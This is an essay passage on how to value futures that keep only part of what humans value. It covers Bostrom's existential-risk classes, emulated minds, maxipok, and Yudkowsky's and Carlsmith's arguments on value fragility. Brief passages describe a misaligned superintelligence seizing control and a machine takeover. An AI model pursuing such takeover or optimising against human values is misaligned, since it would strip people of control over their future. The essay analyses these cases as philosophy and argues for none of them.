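# The expected value of futures that keep only a small part of what humans value

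## What are these futures, and how is their value measured?

People who study humanity's long-term prospects often sort possible futures into those where humanity survives and does well and those where it dies out or something about as bad happens. A common simplification is to value everything in the second group at zero. Some futures fit this scheme poorly because they would destroy most of what people now care about but might still contain machines, minds, or a vast number of hard-working lives. How much such futures are worth is a question for ethics and decision theory, and the answer affects how much effort people should spend on preventing them and what they should be willing to risk in doing so.

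### Three futures

The simplest case is human extinction, for example through a pandemic or a war, after which nothing of moral importance ever takes humanity's place. Extinction followed by a flourishing successor would be a different future, with a different value. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) considered whether a new intelligent species might evolve during the billion or so years for which the Earth may stay habitable. He thought this far from certain, and less likely still if the great apes died out too. He added that such a species could be intelligent and still lack the qualities people have reason to value.

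In grey goo, an idea from the early literature on nanotechnology, mindless self-replicating machines turn the living world into copies of themselves. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat, poison or burn the biosphere, or block out its sunlight. Bostrom used the name "gray goo" only for an accidental release, which worried him less than a malicious one because careful engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical or confine them to sealed environments. The cause hardly affects the value of the outcome, since in both cases a great deal of intricate machinery remains but no one is left to care about it. If the machines consume the whole biosphere, no later species can evolve from it.

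The third case is a heavily populated world of brain emulations, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "ems". To make an em, engineers scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer, producing a robot mind that is still recognisably human. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, this cheap copying leads to a crowded economy whose members work most of the time for wages near subsistence, while the remaining humans live comfortably at its margins. Bostrom calls such a mind an upload, and supposed that a successful upload would keep the memories, skills, values and consciousness of the original. If that is right, the em world is full of people in every sense that matters morally, and anyone who values it at zero needs an argument that isn't needed for grey goo.

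### Expected value and the scale from 0 to 1

Decision theorists compare uncertain prospects by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue service can send either a slow boat that will certainly save 10 people or a fast boat that has a 50% chance of saving 30 and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts the same, the slow boat has an expected value of 10 and the fast boat has 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. Someone who maximises expected value sends the fast boat, despite the risk that it saves nobody.

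Lives saved come in units that anyone can count. Whole futures do not, and so Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, let gambles supply the units. They fix two points. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. By this they mean what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how things could go, which may be some way short of the best future anyone can imagine. Any other future has the value v if it is exactly as good as a gamble with chance v of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The definition fits the arithmetic of the boats:

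v × 1 + (1 − v) × 0 = v

Giving a future the value 0.3 means judging that having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

Some futures may be worse than extinction. To value one, we make extinction the certain option and compare it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and the bad future with probability 1 − p. We adjust p until the two options are equally good. With extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, p + (1 − p)v = 0, so the bad future's value is v = −p/(1 − p). If a 50 per cent chance of the best future makes the gamble as good as extinction, the bad future has a value of −1. If it takes a 90 per cent chance, the value is −9, and v falls without limit as p approaches 1.

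All this assumes that judgements about gambles are orderly in the way that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required in their theory of expected utility. Their conditions are these:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
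- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, does not change which side is better.

If these conditions hold, we can assign every prospect a numerical value, and choosing a zero and a unit fixes all the other numbers, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views don't meet the conditions, for example because they leave certain pairs of outcomes incomparable. They also point out that some non-consequentialist views do meet them, since a person can rank all outcomes and still deny that one must always bring about the best. Continuity seems to me the most demanding of the four conditions here, because someone who thinks that no chance of paradise, however high, could justify any risk of extinction cannot use the scale.

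The number also depends on the moral view used to assign it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. In an illustrative table, they give this future a value of 0.0001 on a view that sets no upper limit to value, and 0.8 on two views that set one. The values differ because the views disagree about how much better the best feasible future would be.

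*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) identifies the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This value is the difference between a history in which humanity survives and one in which it goes extinct, so it excludes anything that is the same in both, such as the pleasures of distant aliens whom humanity never meets. A universe in which humanity's future has zero value can therefore still contain good things.

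### Catastrophes that leave something behind

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe, and the sole aim of maxipok, his rule of thumb for altruists, is to avoid one. He divided existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

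| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Grey goo |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into a society of greatly enhanced, "posthuman" beings | A stable world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthuman society arises, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | One upload becomes far more intelligent than everyone else and imposes its own preferences |
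| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses what people value, or keeps a minuscule degree of it | Competition drives out minds that spend resources on anything unproductive |

Only a bang requires the end of intelligent life. Greaves gives further cases with survivors. In one, a much smaller population lives at subsistence after a nuclear war and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. In another, a totalitarian regime permanently controls the whole world and keeps most future people in misery. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have preserved giant pandas.

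The end of the human species is also not always a catastrophe in this sense. If humans evolved into something else, or another kind of being replaced them, Greaves thinks the change need not be bad from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing need not count as a catastrophe, if those machines then created many other beings whose lives went well.

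The em world is harder to classify. Bostrom's account of the whimper comes close to it. He argued that because uploads can reproduce almost instantly, competition among them would work far faster than biological evolution, and those who spent part of their resources on "hobbies" would lose ground to those who did not. The most profitable activities might be ones nobody today would value, and might not involve consciousness at all. But he allowed that if property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would own a shrinking share of the total without dying out. Whether that amounted to a whimper would depend on how much potential had been lost.

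We have to judge how good the em world is before we can call it an existential catastrophe, so it would be circular to argue that it has little value because it is one. Bostrom made the general point in 2013, when he replaced his four classes with new ones. One of these, "flawed realization", covers civilisations that reach technological maturity but achieve only a small part of the value they could have had, and he noted that putting a scenario in this class requires a value judgement. Even where the label fits, the future's value could be anything from zero up to whatever counts as "a small part".

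### Whose welfare, and how to add it up

Judging how good a future is requires a view about what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of welfare. Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how good or bad it feels. On this account, an em who enjoyed its work would have a good life, whatever its wages.

Preference-satisfactionists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, in some suitable sense of wanting. A being could then do well without much pleasure, if its desires were met. It could also do well because somebody had designed its desires to be easy to meet.

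On the objective list view, some things besides pleasant experience are good for a person, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Someone who lacks these is missing something, even if they feel blissful and want nothing more.

These accounts mostly have the same practical implications today, because money, health and education tend to improve a life according to all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to end once a civilisation can design new kinds of minds. Their example is a future full of "happiness machines" that are in constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist might see this future as close to ideal, while on an objective list view it could lose almost everything of value. A hedonist could make the same objection to a future of striving and achievement that used up resources that could have produced more bliss.

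Measuring a future's value also requires a way to combine the welfare of individual lives into a value for the whole population. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it, including everyone who will ever live. A thousand lives at welfare 1 are then as good as ten lives at welfare 100, and adding a life that is even slightly worth living makes the world better, if nobody else is worse off. This matters a good deal for the em world, which has very many inhabitants who may each have little welfare. Other views assign that world less value. On critical-level views, for instance, a life adds value only to the extent its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold reduces the total.

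### Near zero is not the same as barren

In Bostrom's description of a whimper, the things people value either disappear completely or survive only to a minuscule degree compared with what could have been achieved. It is easy to mistake the second possibility for the first. How small a fraction survives depends on the best achievable future, so the fraction shrinks whenever someone discovers that the best could have been better. Whether a future is barren depends only on what it contains. Grey goo is barren if nothing in it has a mind. So is the future that Bostrom described as wealthy but in a relevant sense "uninhabited", where machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds.

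Because the universe is so large, a future can achieve a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be far from empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, even though it would contain a whole galaxy of ideal lives.

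Bostrom's estimates of humanity's potential lead to still smaller fractions. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years come to about 10^16 lives of normal length. If future minds run mainly on computers and humanity settles the accessible universe, he estimates at least 10^52 lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the best feasible future contains 10^52 lives and that the lives in both futures are equally good. On the total view, a billion years of good lives on Earth then has 10^−36 of the value of the best feasible future, although it contains more than a million times as many people as are alive today.

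A future with a value of 0.00001 rounds to zero at four decimal places, but on the same assumptions it contains as much welfare as 10^47 good lives. It could be far better than today's world in every respect that people ordinarily care about, with more joy and freedom and much less pain. These benefits would be just as real even if another future would have held a hundred thousand times as much value. Even today's world with all its suffering removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

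Anyone who gives this future such a small value must also accept that a guarantee of it is no better than a 1-in-100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Many people will refuse such trades. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to the common-sense intuition that no future is so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. People who share this intuition have a reason to value Common-sense utopia above 0.001 and to doubt moral views that value it less. The intuition gives them no reason to think that a future with a low score is empty.

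A future can also score exactly zero without being empty. On the total view, a million galaxies of happy lives and a million galaxies of equally intense misery add up to zero, the same value as extinction.

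## When can an expected-value calculation ignore the small value that remains?

A calculation can round a future's value from 0.01 down to zero, the same as extinction. Whether this does any harm depends on the choice at hand, because 0.01 may be larger than the other differences between the options. Nick Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk above all other concerns is an example of this rounding, since its arithmetic treats every catastrophe as a total loss.

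### The argument from astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many lives are lost through delay. The energy of stars now goes unused, but an advanced civilisation could use it to support lives worth living. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13. Computers built around a star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Even if all future people are biological, with ten billion per star, the loss is more than 10^13 lives per second.

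Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a small part of the future that a catastrophe would lose entirely. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four".

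The argument requires that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that a good doesn't count for less because it comes later, but it doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom thought both conditions could be relaxed somewhat. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, gets a different answer. If nobody now alive will see the settlement of space, extinction would shorten those people's lives by an average of about 40 years, which is a terrible loss but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit, speed matters as well as safety, because people who die of old age before then would get none of the benefits.

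Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Even with his low estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth, reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, saves 10^8 lives in expectation. Anyone who acts on this concern by following maxipok ranks actions only by the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

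Some existential catastrophes would leave something of value, but this makes little difference to the comparison between safety and speed. If a catastrophe left half the value of success, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million. If it left 99 per cent, the same reduction would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

Other comparisons are less secure. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but argued that Bostrom had not shown that reducing existential risk is the best way to fulfil it. Many other actions might affect that potential, and the huge amount of value at stake counts in their favour too.

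### Adding the value that a catastrophe leaves

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi separate these two kinds of benefit with a formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Px and Kx are the values of P and K under the action, and Pb and Kb are their values under the baseline. The gain in expected value is then

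(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

They call the first term "existential impact", meaning the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second "trajectory impact", meaning the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

MacAskill and Assadi's formula has no term for what happens after a catastrophe, because they measure value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, which sets its value to zero. This is harmless if no action can change how good or bad the catastrophe would be, since the zero of a value scale is a free choice. But K is then the difference in value between catastrophe and success, so it should not be measured from extinction. The formula also misses part of an action's effect if the action changes what a catastrophe would leave behind.

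A version that covers these cases does not appear in their paper but is easy to derive. Keep extinction at zero, and let R be the residual value, the expected value of the future given that a catastrophe has happened. The future is worth PxKx + (1 − Px)Rx under the action and PbKb + (1 − Pb)Rb under the baseline. Subtracting the baseline from the action and collecting terms gives

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Rb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Rx − Rb)

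Avoiding a catastrophe now gains K − R, because humanity would still have R if the catastrophe happened. The new third term is the gain from making catastrophes less bad, multiplied by the chance that one happens.

Suppose that P is 0.8 and K is 0.1. This K is at the top of the range that MacAskill gives in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which also published *Beyond Existential Risk*. He once put the future's expected value, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what is possible, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. With these numbers, three actions compare as follows.

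| Action | Gain if R = 0 | Gain if R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Raise K from 0.1 to 0.101 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Raise R by 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If R is 0.05, a catastrophe loses only half of what success would have been worth, so reducing the risk by a percentage point is worth half as much as it would be if R were 0. Raising R from 0.05 to 0.055 is worth twice as much as that reduction in risk. The value of raising R depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If P were 0.99, leaving a 1% chance of catastrophe, the same increase in R would be worth only 0.00005 instead of 0.001.

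R is an average over very different catastrophes, and many actions would prevent one kind without affecting another. Suppose the 20 per cent risk is split equally between extinction, worth 0, and a permanent future worth 0.1, so that R is again 0.05. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to success gains 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Moving it from the permanent future to success gains nothing, because success is also worth 0.1 on average. The longer formula gives both answers, since each action changes the mix of catastrophes that remain and therefore R.

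Under Bostrom's definition, the future worth 0.1 still counts as an existential catastrophe if losing nine-tenths of humanity's potential is a drastic loss. Someone who followed maxipok would then work as hard to prevent it as to prevent extinction. The definition compares a future with what humanity could have achieved, while an expected-value calculation compares it with what humanity would probably have achieved otherwise.

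An em world can make the same difference in a choice between gambles. Suppose one option gives a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and an em world otherwise, while the other gives an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 1 and the em world e, the options are worth 0.1 + 0.9e and 0.11. The first is therefore better if e is above 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Anyone who counts the em world as zero will choose the second option, and so will anyone who follows maxipok and classes the em world as a catastrophe.

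If the alternative offered 10.1 per cent instead of 11, the em world would only have to be worth more than about 0.0011 to make up the difference. There is therefore no fixed value below which a future is always negligible. When one gamble has a chance p of the best future and the other has a chance p + d, we can ignore the residual future only if its value is well below d/(1 − p).

### Do futures fall into two groups?

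In a 2013 reply to Beckstead that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the premise of a sharp division Dichotomy and state it more exactly. It concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, the probability distribution of this difference has one cluster at low or near-zero value and another at high value, with little in between, and no action can move outcomes outside the clusters.

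The argument from Dichotomy to maxipok uses two further assumptions. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophe cluster. The second is that the differences they can make within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

Even so, the low cluster can matter a good deal. If 20 of a hundred equally likely futures end in extinction, 72 are worth 0.02 and 8 are worth 0.82, the futures worth 0.02 contribute 0.0144 of a total expected value of 0.08, or 18 per cent. Raising each of them to 0.04 would add another 0.0144. Turning poor futures into good ones would add as much only if it raised the probability of a good future from 8 to 9.8 per cent, an increase of more than a fifth. Although the improvement from 0.02 to 0.04 is only a fortieth of the gap between poor and good futures, it has this much effect because it applies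 to 72 futures in a hundred.

How much people can change P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, is disputed. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk significantly reduces the value of mitigating it. This could happen because P depends on the risks of later centuries as well as this one. For example, if each of the ten centuries after this one carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk then raises P by only about 0.001. Pessimists of this kind have more reason than optimists to care about R, because they think a catastrophe is more likely and that each percentage point taken off this century's risk raises P by less.

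Maxipok can also go wrong because futures that avoid catastrophe differ in value. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times.

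If we ignore other risks, the government adds 0.01K of expected value by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05K by making the future worse, a net loss of 0.04K. The government would be worth having only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5 per cent. Someone who followed maxipok would still choose it. The value of catastrophe doesn't affect this example, because the catastrophe is extinction and R is zero.

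One such case is not enough to discredit a rule of thumb. Bostrom never claimed that maxipok is always right, and a simple rule with some bad results can still work better than the rules people would use instead. For example, governments with opposed values might agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on what to do with it. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the stronger claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They illustrate the two standards with 90 per cent and 88 per cent of the maximum. To persuade someone to give up maxipok as a rule of thumb, they would also have to show that people who aimed at something else would usually do better.

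### Would good-enough societies converge on the best one?

Some people might defend Dichotomy by claiming that value has a low upper limit, or that the best uses of resources are far better than all others. Bostrom himself suggested in 2013 that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach "the optimal track" over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90 per cent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape.

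If this is right, it is less clear that an em world belongs in the low cluster. Ems would start with human minds and values, and they would have enormous amounts of time and computing power to reflect. An em society could start badly and improve, unless competition prevented its members from acting on what they learned. Convergence could not improve a grey goo future, because nobody in it could reflect.

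The main objection to convergence is that power doesn't make people good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world without competitors. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Even if moral beliefs automatically motivate people, the dictator could refuse to hear the arguments to keep their original goals. Cultural evolution might push less powerful societies towards a single form, but people who understood the pressure could coordinate to resist it, and the form might not be a good one.

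A more optimistic argument is that if future people are vastly richer, even weak altruism might be enough to direct almost all of their resources towards the good. Most people want things for themselves and also care a little about doing good. Spending on oneself has quickly diminishing returns, while twice as much money can do about twice as much good. Suppose that someone gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and 0.001y from spending y on others. The next unit spent on themselves adds 1/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 1,000. With a fortune of a million, this person would spend 1,000 on themselves and give away the other 99.9 per cent.

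The optimistic argument shows at most that resources will go to whichever wants have the slowest diminishing returns. Some people might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or build endless temples to a god. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Billionaires' giving today offers only weak support for the argument. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

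People who want to promote the good might still disagree about what it is, even if they agree today about the value of health and wealth. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of minds produce them most efficiently.

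Advanced AI could help people reason better and correct their factual mistakes. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they find alien.

The essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so far from what people now want that many who learned them would not act on them. If they don't, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. The second half of this argument seems stronger, because if moral truths exist and can be discovered, we have little idea how much they would motivate minds far more capable than ours.

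### Trade and the division of resources

A future could be very good even if people have different values, because they can trade. Forethought describes one group that would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a smaller group of total utilitarians who want to fill the universe with as much welfare as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wants. In other cases, the same resources could serve both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have plenty of both.

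Trade works less well between groups whose wants grow in proportion to their resources and have little in common. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have almost nothing to offer each other. The outcome then depends heavily on how much each group controls before trading. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in a hundred of those whose wants grow this way, since many other people would be satisfied with less. Even then, altruists would have to agree on what was good before their combined share could do much for any one view.

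Another danger is that a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the good that trade produced. Concentrated power would also make trade less useful, because the few people in charge might all lack good values.

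MacAskill and Assadi point out that the value of the future can fall anywhere between the two clusters if groups keep their own territories and use them differently. Suppose that value is proportional to the resources used well, and that one group uses its share as well as possible while everyone else produces nothing of value. The future is worth 0.3 if that group has 30 per cent of the resources and 0.4 if it has 40 per cent. Giving groups with better values a slightly larger share would therefore improve the future even if it didn't prevent a catastrophe.

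Dividing resources can also raise R. If a catastrophe left 2 per cent of all resources with people who used them as well as possible, and the other 98 per cent produced nothing good or bad, the future would be worth 0.02 on the same assumptions. Bostrom's "hobbyist" uploads, who survive in a competitive economy because the law protects their property, could keep such a share. In the earlier example, with K at 0.1 and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, increasing that share from 2 to 2.5 per cent would add 0.001 to the expected value, more than the 0.0008 gained by cutting the risk by one percentage point when R is 0.02.

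If a very large number of groups divided the resources, something like Dichotomy might hold again. Good and bad territories would average out, so nearly every future that reached the division would have about the same total value, and humanity's main task would be to survive until then. But the averaging works only if territories turn out good or bad independently. Groups that started with similar values, or lived under the same institutions, could all produce bad territories.

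All this assumes that the effects last. A focus on survival could be defended on the grounds that the effects of any change short of the end of civilisation eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify only maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. An em world would count as survival under that rule, but grey goo would not. They also reject the premise, because they think lock-in, where civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI systems that can copy themselves exactly could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them forever.

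### A weaker form of Dichotomy

One commenter on the paper finds the strict form of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi attack implausible and prefers a weaker one. In the weaker form, most lock-ins that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would make the world less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. This allows exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

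Suppose R is less than a tenth of K. Counting catastrophes as zero then overstates the value of avoiding one by at most a ninth, because the true gain, K − R, is at least 0.9K. This error is small compared with our uncertainty about P and K, so people deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes in general can ignore it.

The error from ignoring R matters more when an action can change how much value remains after a catastrophe. If P is 0.8 and K is 0.1, raising R from 0.005 to just under 0.01 would still leave R below a tenth of K. But the increase would be worth almost 0.001, about the same as reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

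The baseline for the 10 per cent also matters. If a locked-in future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future, and an open future is also worth 10 per cent of it on average, lock-in does not reduce expected value.

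## Why might losing one part of human values leave almost nothing?

The weaker form of Dichotomy assumes that a future that misses the best outcomes will usually miss them by a wide margin. This could happen because the future lacks one part of what humans value and the rest is worth little without it. It could also happen because the future lacks no part of what humans value but uses its resources in ways that are merely good, when the best uses would have been a thousand times better. If either is true of most catastrophes, the residual value R is close to zero even when minds and a great deal of activity survive.

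### A mind that never gets bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known argument about missing values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this one. It finds the single experience that scores highest by its own standards, then replays it until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach.

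Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this last case was possible, because he was still confused about consciousness. He thought each of these futures was worthless because it had lost just one part of human values. He claimed that more than one such loss would make the future worthless, but not that every such loss would.

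Intelligence helps a mind achieve what it wants, so even a superintelligent mind that doesn't want novelty makes no mistake by its own standards when it repeats itself. It would have no reason to give itself a new desire that got in the way of its existing ones.

A mind could also succeed without boredom. Every capable mind has to try new things for a while, because it can't know in advance which option is best. But if it has a million choices to make and finds an almost unbeatable option after a thousand, it does best by repeating that option for the remaining 999,000. In Yudkowsky's view, humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake because natural selection turned something that once helped our ancestors reproduce into an unconditional desire. Most minds that simply maximised some goal would explore only as much as the goal required.

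Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he thinks it will exist only if someone wants it to. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value. A "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would fill the universe with paperclips. He makes this argument in reply to readers who think it provincial to insist on human values, since a galaxy of beings unlike us might find great value in goals of their own.

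The weakest step in this argument is the claim that valuable things appear only when something that values them creates them. Human beings are a counterexample. Natural selection has no goals, yet it produced creatures who love each other and enjoy music. Yudkowsky could reply that a mind in complete control of the universe would leave no room for such accidents.

One commenter on the essay raised a similar objection. Natural selection tends to produce animals that feel something like pleasure and pain again and again, so a world shaped by other evolved creatures would probably contain lives that matter. The commenter valued an octopus's life much less than a human's but more than a paperclip. Anyone who disagrees has to decide how quickly value declines as we go back through our own ancestors, since *Homo erectus* didn't have our values either.

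A second reader answered that a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, even one with art and science, would contain nothing of value because no humans would be there to value it. A third imagined choosing whether human extinction would be followed by such a civilisation or by no advanced civilisation ever again, and was willing to give up something to get the octopuses. This reader also pointed out that caring about a creature's welfare is different from sharing its values, since we can want a dog to be happy without wanting what the dog wants.

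I think the octopus objection refutes the claim that such a future would contain almost nothing of worth, but it doesn't settle how that future compares with the best feasible one. If the octopuses used the same resources a thousandth as well, their civilisation would be worth 0.001 as much and could still contain more happiness than all of human history.

### When two measures come apart

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a broader lesson that people often draw from Yudkowsky's work. On this view, if a powerful agent optimises very hard for slightly wrong values, the result tends to be worthless or horrible. This idea is called value fragility, and it could apply to any two sets of values that differ a little.

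Losing one part of human values might leave almost nothing, and the closest thing to a formal argument Carlsmith has seen for this is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In an orchard, the sweetest fruit is often the ripest and most nourishing, so sweetness is a good guide to what to eat. But a chemist who pushes sweetness to an extreme, searching through everything a laboratory can make, will find that the sweetest substance has no nourishment at all.

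The same could happen with values. The right values and slightly wrong ones rank most familiar options in a similar order. An extremely powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the two rankings may be unrelated. If they are, knowing that an outcome is the best possible by the wrong values gives us no information about how good it is by the right ones. We should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is nearly always worthless.

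Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland in California, it doesn't matter which train line a passenger takes, because they all go the same way. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But Alexander suggests that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

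Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two rankings stop agreeing. If they only become less similar, the best outcome by the wrong values will still be better than a random one.

He also passes on an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples delete a whole value. This is a very specific kind of slight difference, and it can have very different results from changing the value's weight. Suppose a civilisation divides its resources between happiness, with share x, and variety, with share y, and that the value of the result is √(xy). An equal split is best and gives 0.5. A mind that optimises as hard as it can but doesn't care about variety spends everything on happiness and gets √(1 × 0) = 0. A mind that optimises just as hard but cares somewhat too much about happiness splits its resources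 60 to 40 and gets √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49, or 98 per cent of the best result.

Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim that Yudkowsky made elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI would create from it would fall rapidly. Such an error changes what the AI makes, whereas the error in the 60–40 split changes only how much it makes of each thing. Value fragility is therefore more plausible if small errors would change what counts as happiness. We don't know how many different things would count, so we can't tell how likely an AI with a slightly wrong description is to make none of them.

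### The same argument between people

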